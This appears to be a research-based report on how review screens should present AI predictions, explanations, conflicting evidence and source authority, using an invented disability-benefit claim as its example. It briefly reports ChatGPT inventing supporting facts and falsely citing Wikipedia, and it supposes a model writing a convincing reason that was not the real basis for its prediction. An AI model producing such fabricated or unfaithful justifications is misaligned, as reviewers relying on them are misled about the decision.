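Marusich and colleagues tested written justifications in a preregistered experiment with 320 people. Participants saw a table of facts about a student or an adult, along with a model's prediction of whether the student would pass or the adult earned above a threshold. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw one of the three kinds of explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). But people followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), and an exploratory analysis indicated that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanation increased reliance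 less than the neutral one, perhaps because people noticed that it was trying to persuade them.

### The field experiment at MIT Solve

Lane and colleagues studied a real selection process at MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. MIT Solve had 48 proposals for improving access to health care, and 228 people, some of them experts, screened the proposals for the next round. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion, and with the recommendation and a written rationale.

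Screeners working alone made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. This rose to 73% with a bare recommendation and 75% with a rationale, so on average the rationale seems to have added very little. The average hides a split, though. The table shows how often people agreed when the AI recommended rejection:

| Grounds for rejection | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
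| Objective: facts can settle it | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Subjective: a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 55% |

The rationale made no significant difference where screeners could compare it with facts in the proposal. On matters of judgement, where they had less to compare it with, it increased agreement by more than 11 percentage points (p = 0.006). Expertise had no measurable effect on this increase.

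More agreement might have been a good thing if the AI had been the better judge, but accounts of this experiment differ on whether it was. In the April 2025 version, external ratings showed that screeners with bare recommendations selected better proposals than the other two groups. The abstract of a conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both AI groups did better than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article about the research, reports an improvement only for bare recommendations and adds that rationales led screeners to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. In all three accounts, the rationale brought no gain in quality over the bare recommendation.

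### The cost of checking

In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested a reason for results like these. If people trade effort against accuracy, as in *When Thinking Pays Off*, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task unaided. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives Vasconcelos's example of an earlier reading-comprehension experiment. People could check the AI's answer by reading the passage themselves or by working through the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so it was no surprise that people just accepted the answer.

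Suppose, for illustration, that 22 of every 100 proposed refusals are wrong and that a careful check always reveals the error. If the reviewer has to read the whole file, which takes 40 minutes, finding each error takes about three hours. If the reason for the refusal includes the relevant page and rule, and checking them takes four minutes, finding each error takes about 18 minutes. If the reason includes neither, the reviewer still needs 40 minutes to read the file, plus the time it takes to read the reason.

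The newer experiments mostly fit this argument. Highlighted words don't make it easier to check whether a news story is true, nor does a paragraph about a student's absences and study time make it easier to check whether the student passed, since no rule connects those facts to passing. The argument therefore predicts no benefit in either case, and the experiments found none. This is fairly weak support, however, because neither experiment varied how hard checking was while keeping everything else the same.

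The argument is also hard to reconcile with explanations that do harm. If people only weighed the effort involved, an explanation that didn't help them check should not change their reliance. But the neutral explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment increased reliance, as did the rationales for subjective rejections at MIT Solve. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, raters did worse on wrong predictions when they saw reasoning and a verdict.

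One way to repair the argument is to distinguish the effort of checking from the effort of feeling that one has checked. Reading a sensible paragraph is quick and feels like checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. Eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be deciding on. Participants welcomed the explanations, but neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people opened fewer documents when they had an explanation. In both cases the explanation replaced some checking, although neither experiment showed that this made decisions worse.

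### A poor reason and a checkable one

A poor reason for the invented refusal would be:

> The available medical evidence does not indicate a restriction in mobility sufficient to meet the qualifying criteria.

A reason that names no document, distance or limit may sound official, but it would fit almost any refused claim. To check it, the reviewer would have to decide the case from scratch.

A checkable reason can follow the FDA's pattern, with a page number and a count of the documents added:

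> The decision is to refuse because the walking distance of 200 m (GP letter, March 2025, page 1) exceeds the 20 m limit (rule version 6). The decision is based on one of the two medical documents.

This reason is wrong, but a reviewer can find that out quickly. The version number shows that it uses the old limit, and "1 of 2" shows that there is another document to open. The reason is also shorter than many written justifications, which matters if people are going to read it.

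The software should fill in this reason from the values and settings the model used to make the prediction. If a language model writes the reason instead, it may use the same format but give the limit as 50 metres, because that is the current rule and makes a better argument. The reviewer would then have a precise reason that can be checked but wasn't the basis for the prediction. A language model could still help with the wording, as long as the software inserts the figures and the reviewer can see which parts are generated.

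This format works because the invented benefit depends on a distance and a limit. Subjective criteria, such as whether a proposal is promising, may have no equivalent of "200 is more than 20". The reason can still name the passage behind each judgement, but two careful reviewers may read the passage and disagree. The rationales at MIT Solve also had the most influence when criteria were subjective, so an office might do better to leave rationales out in those cases.

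### When only disagreement needs a reason

Offices often want reasons from reviewers as well. Suppose an office lets reviewers accept a prediction with one click but requires a written explanation for overriding it. The rule seems sensible because an override is unusual and someone may have to defend it later, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A reviewer with a slight doubt about the refusal can spend ten minutes writing it up or accept the prediction in one second.

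In the terms of signal detection, this should raise the reviewer's threshold for "the model is wrong" without making them any better at recognising errors. Take the invented screen B from earlier, where reviewers handled 200 cases with a d' of 1.28 and a threshold of 0.51. If the writing requirement raised the threshold to 1.0, the results would be roughly:

| | No written reason | Reason for overrides only |
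|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions caught (of 40) | 22 | 14 |
| Right predictions overturned (of 160) | 20 | 8 |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 83% |

Accuracy goes up even though eight more of the model's errors go uncorrected. As with screens A and B, whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The size of the shift is an assumption, and the experiments above didn't test this kind of writing requirement.

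The MIT Solve experiment had a milder imbalance. Screeners had to select the criterion a proposal failed if they rejected it, but didn't have to select one if they passed it. GPT-4 gave a recommendation for each criterion, so screeners who followed its advice to reject already knew which criterion to select. This may explain a little of the increase in rejections, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the influence of the advice itself.

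Requiring reasons only for overrides also leaves the office with incomplete records. Supervisors can read why reviewers overrode the model and correct the bad overrides. When a reviewer accepts the model's output, the record is only a click, so supervisors can't tell whether the reviewer spent 40 minutes on the file or none.

Kokje and colleagues tested another way of treating disagreement differently from agreement. In one of their face-matching experiments, people first decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They followed the advice less often than people who saw it from the start, and rejected wrong advice more confidently. Across the three experiments, however, delaying or withholding advice also made people ignore more of it when it was correct, and overall performance didn't change significantly. When advice appears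 only after a disagreement, a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the model gets no prompt to reconsider.

The simplest remedy is to ask for the same short reason whichever way the reviewer decides. For the invented claim, the form could have three fields: the walking distance, the document it came from, and the limit with its version. Filling them in might take 30 seconds, or 100 minutes over 200 cases, which is a real but modest amount of extra work. The fields should start empty. If the software copies in the model's figures, the reviewer can again accept with one click, and the record will look as if they checked something when they may not have. With empty fields, a reviewer who accepts the refusal has to enter "200 m, GP letter, 20 m, version 6", and a supervisor who later reads that line can see both mistakes.

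## Showing evidence that goes against the prediction

A reviewer who reads "based on one of the two medical documents" still has to open the other document to find out that it undermines the refusal. The software could instead show the specialist's figure of 40 metres beside the prediction. How it should do that depends on why the two figures differ.

### Kinds of conflict

In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained language models to sort out conflicts between documents before answering a question. The model judges whether each document supports an answer, assigns the whole set to one of five types taken from earlier work by Cattan and colleagues, and then answers or declines to. The types are no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research findings, outdated information, and misinformation. A balanced summary suits a real difference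 of opinion, but the answer should identify any document that is outdated or wrong.

These types cover only conflicts among documents. On a review screen, the evidence can also contradict the prediction. The layouts below follow from the distinctions, not from experiments:

| Kind of conflict | Invented example | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources disagree on a fact | Two doctors see the claimant in the same week and report 200 m and 40 m | Both figures side by side in the same format, with neither preselected |
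| A newer source replaces an older one | Version 7 of the rule replaces version 6 | The 50 m limit, with the 20 m limit marked "replaced on 1 July 2026" |
| Sources answer different questions | One report covers walking, another covers standing | Separate headings and no conflict warning |
| A source is wrong | Someone has filed another patient's letter | The letter, marked as being about someone else |
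| The evidence contradicts the prediction | 40 m is within the 50 m limit, but the model proposes refusal | The passage beside the prediction, with a note that the model did not use it |

The conflict between the two medical documents in the invented claim is hard to classify. They are eighteen months apart, so the claimant's condition may have worsened, which would make the GP's letter out of date. But the documents may also differ because the GP asked about walking while the specialist watched the claimant walk. Labelling the letter "outdated" would settle that question before the reviewer has looked at it. It would be safer to show the dates and methods and keep the label for cases like the rule, where the replacement is on record. People sometimes disagree about the type of conflict too. Pairs of reviewers who classified Mishra and colleagues' training examples chose the same type 83%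 of the time.

### Miller's proposal: evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that software should usually stop recommending answers and instead give evidence for and against whatever answer the person is considering. He calls this evaluative AI, and it is the idea behind hypothesis-driven displays. Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and then points out its strengths and weaknesses. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, all but three chose Prudence, but this didn't test which friend helps people make better decisions.

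Miller's main example is a doctor diagnosing a skin lesion:

1. The software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three likely ones, without choosing between them.
2. The doctor selects one, such as basal cell carcinoma.
3. The screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itchiness and a recent change of colour).
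4. The doctor examines other diagnoses in the same way and makes the decision.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin cancer images.

An ordinary explanation gives evidence for the model's answer and against the alternatives. Miller wants reviewers to see evidence for and against every option, even those the model rates as unlikely. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A reviewer of the invented claim who leaned towards "refuse" could do the same by selecting that answer and reading the evidence against it, which would include the specialist's 40 metres.

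Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. A benefit office partly fits both cases, because it makes thousands of decisions and each one matters a great deal to the claimant. Miller also concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing both sides is unlikely to be less work.

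### Weight of evidence

A list of points for and against doesn't show how much each point matters. One way to measure that is the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln[P(e|h) / P(e|not h)]

Here h is the hypothesis, e is a piece of evidence, and P(e|h) is the probability of finding that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The fraction in the brackets is the likelihood ratio. Its natural logarithm, ln, is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis, negative when it counts against it and zero when it makes no difference. The logarithm also makes the weights easy to combine, because they add up:

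ln(odds after the evidence) = ln(odds before) + the sum of the weights

In the invented claim, let h be "the claimant is entitled to the benefit", and suppose that the odds of h are even before anyone reads the file, so their logarithm is 0. Suppose also that a GP letter like this one is a third as likely for a claimant who is entitled as for one who is not, and that a specialist's report like this one is eight times as likely.

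| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GP letter: 200 m | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| Specialist's report: 40 m | 8 | +2.08 |
| Both | 8/3 | +0.98 |

Odds of 8 to 3 mean a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. If only one in four claimants were entitled to begin with, the same two documents would give 47%, so a screen that shows the final percentage should also show the starting probability.

The weights also depend on the rule. If the office had estimated its likelihood ratios from decisions under version 6, when 40 metres was over the limit, the specialist's report could appear on the wrong side of the screen.

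Adding the weights also requires that, if we already knew whether the claimant was entitled, reading one document would not help us predict the content of the other. This fails if both reports rest on one examination. Suppose two doctors each reported 40 metres after reading the same test result, and each report had a likelihood ratio of 8. Adding the weights would give a probability of over 98%, but the single finding behind both reports justifies only 89%. If the doctors instead reported 200 and 40 metres from the same test, at least one of them must have misreported it. Adding the weights cannot show which, so the reviewer needs the test result. The screen should therefore mark documents that share a source.

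### When a conflict should send a case to review

A claim with a single document and a likelihood ratio of 8/3 would also come out at 73%, although nothing in its file disagrees. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, propose a score that separates the two situations. Call the total weight of the supporting evidence S⁺ and the total weight of the opposing evidence, ignoring its minus sign, S⁻. Then:

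conflict = 2 × (the smaller of S⁺ and S⁻) / (S⁺ + S⁻)

The score is 0 when all the evidence points the same way and 1 when the two sides balance. It is 0 for the claim with one document and 2 × 1.10 / 3.18 = 0.69 for the claim with two.

Opoku and Banahene also define a flip margin, the amount of evidence that would have to move from the winning side to the losing side to make them equal. This is half the difference between S⁺ and S⁻, so it is 0.49 for both claims. That is half of all the evidence in the simple claim but only 15% of the evidence in the conflicted one, so a fairly small misjudgement of the two documents could reverse the conflicted decision.

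A high conflict score predicts mistakes on some tasks but not on others. In tests on 22 data sets, including some from health care and finance, conflict helped to identify wrong predictions on several tasks even after the researchers accounted for the model's confidence. Adding conflict raised the usual measure, the chance that a wrong prediction gets a higher risk score than a right one, by up to 0.144. In some finance tasks, however, confident predictions with little conflict were riskier. Opoku and Banahene therefore recommend first using cases with known outcomes to check whether high or low conflict signals mistakes. Without this check, an office could send its safest cases to review.

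The score also covers only the evidence the model used. If the model had not used the specialist's report, the score would show no conflict in the invented claim. A simpler trigger would catch this by applying the current rule to every walking distance in the file and sending the case to review if the outcomes differ, as they do here. If the specialist had written 150 metres, the doctors would still disagree, but the decision would be the same.

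This check has to use the limit in the rule in force, not the one in the model's settings. Under version 6, both distances lead to a refusal and the trigger does not activate. A UK office may need a person to review every such refusal anyway, in which case the trigger could assign a second reviewer or allow more time.

### Two tests of evaluative AI

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled comparison. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. Participants divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each was. One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to. A third, the hypothesis-driven group, saw the evidence for and against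 all three prices but no prediction.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Display | Brier score | Overreliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with its evidence | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, without the prediction | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

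(For the groups that saw no prediction, the last two columns count whether people happened to agree with it.)

The hypothesis-driven group was more accurate than the other two and took no longer. Its members were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, not just more sceptical. If we count rejecting a wrong prediction as a hit, these averages give a discrimination ability (d') of about 0.6 for this group, compared with 0.3 for people who saw the prediction and 0.1 for people who saw unlabelled evidence. All three figures are low, though, and no group worked without assistance.

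Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, did include such a group. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for good estimates.

| Display | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 |
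| Evidence for and against | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The differences were not significant (p = 0.154), but the evaluative AI group had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would earn. Kornowicz describes the group's use of the evidence as superficial. Only 63% of the group opened the evidence in every round, and people usually clicked both buttons within a few seconds of each other, which looks more like opening everything than testing an idea. Still, about the same share opened every document in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, so this level of use was not low by the standards of this research.

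The results may conflict less than they seem to. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which makes scepticism more useful. Compared with showing the prediction, their hypothesis-driven display reduced over-reliance by 20.6 percentage points and increased under-reliance by 6.6. At those rates, people would judge predictions more accurately overall only if the model were wrong at least 24% of the time. Kornowicz's model was wrong on 5 of his 20 cases, or 25%, just above that threshold, so he might have found no overall improvement even if Le and colleagues' effect had carried over in full. If a model were wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, people would catch about 21 more errors at the same rates but overturn about 60 more correct predictions.

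In Kornowicz's study, the comparison closest to Le and colleagues' was also secondary. His participants did slightly better with evidence alone (0.185) than with evidence and a recommendation (0.201). The difference is in the same direction as in the earlier test, but chance could explain it.

Other differences may have mattered too. Kornowicz's question had only two possible answers, so every fact for one was a fact against the other, and exploring the alternative revealed nothing new. A decision to refuse or grant something has the same structure. The study's scores were also noisy because each person made only four estimates.

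Both tests used laypeople, and the evidence in both was limited to facts the model had already taken into account. Neither could show what happens when a screen presents something the model missed, like the specialist's report. Le and colleagues also found that people followed the evidence when it was misleading. In a smaller study where participants explained their choices, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to "medium", and everyone with the hypothesis-driven display chose it, although the right answer was "high".

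### What later experiments add

No one seems to have directly replicated either test. Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy with a hypothesis-driven display in their word puzzles. *Domain 2*, an undated project page, describes a comparison of the two kinds of display for skin cancer diagnosis that includes interviews, but it gives no results.

The most relevant experiment with experts is in Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues' *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). They asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs in up to six difficult sepsis cases. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment.

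| What the physician saw | Best-rated treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians did not do significantly better or worse with any of the three kinds of advice than with no AI, but those who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. The quality of the recommendations doesn't explain this difference, since physicians who always followed them would have chosen well only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, physicians tended to choose a treatment close to the recommended one, and those adjusted choices were often better. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

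The software offered treatments without evidence for and against them, so the study did not test Miller's proposal. It casts doubt on the assumption that experts reason better when the software does not recommend one answer. It also shows that a warning can mislead. When the options to avoid included good treatments, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% without AI to 4.1%.

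### Arguing both sides

A language model can also write the case for and against a claim. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to judge whether 20 claims based on Wikipedia were true or false, with 16 people in each group. One group saw a single explanation from ChatGPT, including its verdict. Another saw contrastive explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. A third saw passages from Wikipedia.

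| Display | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Contrastive explanations, which argue both sides, greatly reduced overreliance, but people also benefited less from correct verdicts. Because ChatGPT's single explanation was right 78% of the time, replacing it with a contrastive one would lower overall accuracy by about six percentage points. The contrastive explanations were not significantly better than the passages in either column. The groups were so small that only the large differences deserve much confidence, but the debate display in Jain and colleagues' much larger experiment also had disappointing results.

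One problem was that ChatGPT invented facts to support the wrong answer. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT's explanation against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but its explanation in favour repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. People who compared only how convincing the two explanations sounded could not tell which was correct.

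An alternative is to show objections only when people are likely to need them. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked laypeople to answer science questions and doctors to make diagnoses, and had them rate their trust in the AI out of 10 after each case. When trust was above 8, some participants saw one or two reasons why the next prediction might be wrong. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%. Showing objections every time helped less, and with an overconfident AI, it made people's decisions worse than showing none.

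Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and participants learned the right answer after every case, which a benefits reviewer doesn't. An office would also have to keep asking reviewers how much they trust the model, because the researchers could not estimate trust reliably from behaviour alone. But the result fits a familiar pattern, in which people stop reading warnings that appear on every case.

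### False balance

Giving a weak objection the same space as strong evidence can mislead a reviewer, as can hiding a strong objection. Suppose the invented file also contains a neighbour's letter saying that the claimant "gets about quite well", with a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Its weight is −0.11, compared with +2.08 for the specialist's report. A two-column list would show the GP's and neighbour's evidence against the claim and only the specialist's report for it. A reviewer who counts the items would get two to one for refusal, although the combined weights still give a probability of entitlement of about 71%.

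A bar beside each item, with its length proportional to the item's weight, would correct that impression. But the bars are only as accurate as the likelihood ratios used to draw them, and Le and colleagues' misleading house shows how readily people follow a long bar. Each bar therefore needs a link to the passage it represents. An office that can't estimate the ratios would do better to leave out the bars and order the items by importance, which requires deciding how much authority each source carries.

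Evidence should appear in two opposing columns only when the disagreement is unresolved, so the layout should depend on the type of conflict. A screen that listed "limit 20 m (version 6)" opposite "limit 50 m (version 7)" would present a repealed rule as if it were a second opinion.

Designers should also allow a column to stay empty. A language model that has to produce an objection will usually produce one, whether or not the file supports it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT sometimes gave the same answer twice instead of arguing for the wrong side. Participants took this as a sign that the answer was right, and relied on such agreement in 27% of their explanations. A template that always required three points for and three against would remove that clue. "No evidence against this found in either medical document" is more useful than a made-up objection, provided that the software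 did search both.

The invented refusal does have a strong objection, and it fits in a short note beside the prediction:

> A specialist's report from September 2026 records 40 m, which supports granting the benefit under the current 50 m limit. The model did not use this report.

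## Showing how much authority each source carries

In the invented example, the reviewer now has a GP's report that the claimant can walk 200 metres and a specialist's report that they can walk 40, and has to decide how much weight each deserves. Source authority is the weight a source should carry in a particular decision, based on the law, the author's expertise or the quality of the method. It varies with the question, so the GP's letter may be the best source on how long the claimant has been ill but a poor one on how far they can walk today.

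### The parts of authority

Suppose the GP in the invented claim has treated the claimant for nine years and wrote down the claimant's own estimate of their walking distance. The specialist works in rehabilitation medicine, met the claimant once and measured the distance they walked along a corridor.

| Part of authority | What the reviewer needs to know | In the invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rank | Does the office have to follow this source? | It has to follow version 7 of the rule, but neither doctor |
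| Competence on the point | Is the author an expert on this particular matter? | The specialist is an expert on mobility; the GP is a generalist |
| Quality of method | How did the author find out? | The specialist measured; the GP asked |
| Closeness to the facts | How much did the author see, and how recently? | The GP has seen the claimant for years; the specialist saw them once, but more recently |
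| Independence | Did the author rely on another source in the file? | The specialist took a new measurement |

The US disability benefits system uses a list much like this one. The Social Security Administration's regulation *How we consider and articulate medical opinions and prior administrative medical findings*, which covers claims filed since 27 March 2017, gives no medical opinion automatic weight, even if it comes from the claimant's own doctor. The most important factors are supportability (how well the doctor's findings and explanations back up the opinion) and consistency with the other evidence. Officials also consider the doctor's specialism and relationship with the claimant, including whether the doctor examined them. They must always explain how they applied the first two factors, but they have to explain the others only when two differing opinions are equally well supported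 and equally consistent.

The Social Security Administration's staff instructions, *Evaluating Medical Opinions and Prior Administrative Medical Findings* (2017), add that officials should look for conflicts within a single source's evidence. They should also consider whether evidence received after an opinion makes it less persuasive, as the specialist's report might do to the GP's letter in the invented claim.

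Under UK case law, a tribunal may in some cases prefer the evidence of a GP who has treated the claimant for many years, and in others that of a specialist in the condition. Osborne quotes a ruling to this effect in *Weighing medical evidence*, an older article for welfare advisers.

### How law and medicine grade sources

Lawyers grade earlier decisions by whether anyone has to follow them. The decision maker must follow a binding decision and may follow a persuasive one. An overruled decision is one that a higher court has rejected.

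Staff guidance from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions contains detailed rules on how much authority different sources carry. Staff must follow decisions of the Upper Tribunal and the higher courts on questions identical to the one they are deciding. If two Upper Tribunal decisions conflict, a reported one (which an editorial board has selected for publication) carries more weight than an unreported one, and a decision by two or three judges outweighs a decision by one. Staff should also consider relevant evidence given to an employment tribunal, but they don't have to adopt the tribunal's conclusions.

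Authority can vary within a document too. Each reported decision begins with a headnote, a short summary of the facts and the ruling, which according to the DWP "carries no authority". A program that searches for short, clear passages could easily pick the headnote. The reviewer would then see an official-looking quotation from a binding decision, but the quoted text itself would not be binding.

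A decision can also lose its force without a court overruling it. US judges deciding disability claims used to need "specific and legitimate" reasons for rejecting an examining doctor's opinion. The Ninth Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, held that a 2017 regulation had displaced both this case law and the court's ranking of doctors by their relationship with the claimant. The older rulings are still genuine and come from the right court, so a screen that showed only the court's name would make them look binding.

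Medicine has a widely used scheme called GRADE, which Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, set out in its current basic form. It rates the certainty of a body of research as high, moderate, low or very low. As Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, explain, randomised trials begin as high-certainty evidence. The people grading the research can then lower the rating for five reasons, which the review protocol *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings* defines:

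- **Risk of bias:** errors in how researchers designed, ran or analysed the studies.
- **Imprecision:** random error, often because the studies were small.
- **Inconsistency:** results that differ a lot between studies.
- **Indirectness:** studies of somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question.
- **Publication bias:** a tendency for journals to publish positive results more often or faster.

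Suppose several randomised trials find that a treatment helps people walk further. The evidence starts with a high rating. If the trials lost track of many patients, the rating might drop to moderate. It might drop again to low if all the patients were under 60 but the question is about people over 80. Each outcome gets its own rating, so the same trials could provide good evidence about walking and poor evidence about side effects. GRADE's standard tables show the reasons next to the rating, according to the summary points in HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a post on a health information forum.

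A benefit office can't use GRADE to rate the GP's letter in the invented claim, because GRADE applies to research on groups of people and the letter is about one person. But the office could still rate a source separately for each question and show what raised or lowered the rating, as in GRADE.

### Why a single trust score isn't enough

Reducing all this to one number can hide how the sources differ. Suppose a program marks each document in the invented claim out of 5 for competence, method and closeness to the facts. The GP's letter gets 3, 2 and 5, and the specialist's report gets 5, 3 and 2. Both total 10 out of 15, so the screen shows "Trust: 67%" beside each. The reviewer can't see that the specialist is stronger on competence and method, which matter most for judging a distance, or that the GP's advantage is knowing the claimant's history.

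A total score also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which makes no sense for legal rank. Version 6 of the invented rule had an official author and precise wording, and might lose only a few points for no longer being in force, even though the office can't apply it to this claim.

People may not agree on what the number means. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots, reports on interviews with eight young AI users about confidence percentages. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. A label such as "Trust: 67%" would be at least as ambiguous.

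### What labels do to judgement

The simplest alternative to a score is a label showing who wrote something. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested how such labels affect people's ability to spot bad arguments. They showed 505 American adults 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice merely because it is traditional. Each participant saw either no labels or the same one of four labels on every comment, and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. The comments were the same under every label.

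| Label | Rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |

The two labels that put a human first raised the ratings of fallacious comments by almost a point compared with no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. People seem to have become worse at telling good arguments from bad ones rather than more lenient, since leniency should have raised the ratings of sound comments as well. They were no less confident, and they finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully.

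The experiment suggests that a reassuring name can discourage people from checking the reasoning. It doesn't show that an office should remove authors' names, because its labels were designed to contain no useful information. Real labels often do contain some, since a rehabilitation specialist probably knows more about walking than a GP.

That matters in disability cases because experts and officials can reason badly too. The Upper Tribunal's *LB v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2025) warns that it is dangerous to infer how limited a claimant is from the treatment they have or haven't had. Such an inference can be right, but a tribunal that relies on one should explain it carefully. If the specialist in the invented claim had written "no painkillers, so no significant pain", their expertise in mobility would not make that conclusion safe.

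Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, tested the effect of source labels separately from that of writing style. They wrote financial advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the recommendation and main reasons the same. Each of the 285 American participants rated four pieces of advice, with a correct label, a wrong label or none. Compared with no label, an expert label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.225 standard deviations, a small effect (p = .017), and made people slightly more willing to follow the advice. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on the style of the advice.

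Style affected participants' rankings even without labels. When they compared all three versions side by side, 47.8% ranked the expert style first, 31.5% the online community style, and 20.7% the AI style. All three versions made the same recommendation, so the study can't show that people would follow worse advice if it sounded professional. But a language model can easily produce a professional tone, so the tone is poor evidence of expertise.

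The chatbot study by Warren and colleagues also included a much larger experiment, in which labels mattered less. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer, which was either right or wrong, came with source icons, one of three displays of confidence, a combination of sources and confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. These ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Source icons produced slightly more initial trust than a confidence percentage, but the difference disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right.

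That disappearance offers little reassurance to a benefit office, because its reviewers rarely learn the right answer. The effects may have been so small because participants couldn't open the sources and had no decision to make.

The participants in these three experiments were members of the public on online panels, not professional reviewers, and nothing depended on their judgements. The best evidence about professionals here comes from the appeals that Osborne describes, in which tribunals had preferred reports from the DWP's medical service without properly weighing them against other evidence. One tribunal praised a report as the work of a trained expert and ignored complaints that a doctor who hadn't carried out the examination had altered and signed it. These cases show that professionals can defer to evidence because of its source, but successful appeals can't show how often they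 do.

### Signs of authority without the authority

A program that grades sources has to rely on signs it can detect, such as an author's name, a date or a statement that a doctor has reviewed the page. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) counted these signs on the pages ChatGPT cited when they asked it 100 health questions in January. Of the 615 citations, 64.7% led to pages with no named author, and 7.0% led to pages that gave an author's name and credentials.

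| Type of source | Pages with a medical review statement |
|---|---|
| Commercial health sites | 71.1% |
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 49.5% |
| Government | 13.4% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 11.4% |

A program that awarded points for review statements would favour commercial sites over health agencies and journals. Journals have reviewers by definition and don't need to mention them on every page, while a commercial site has more reason to advertise its checks. The commercial group included the brand websites of Tylenol and Benadryl, whose owners have an interest in what people read about those drugs. Awarding points for recent dates would put journals last, since only 2.9% of the journal pages were dated 2024 or later.

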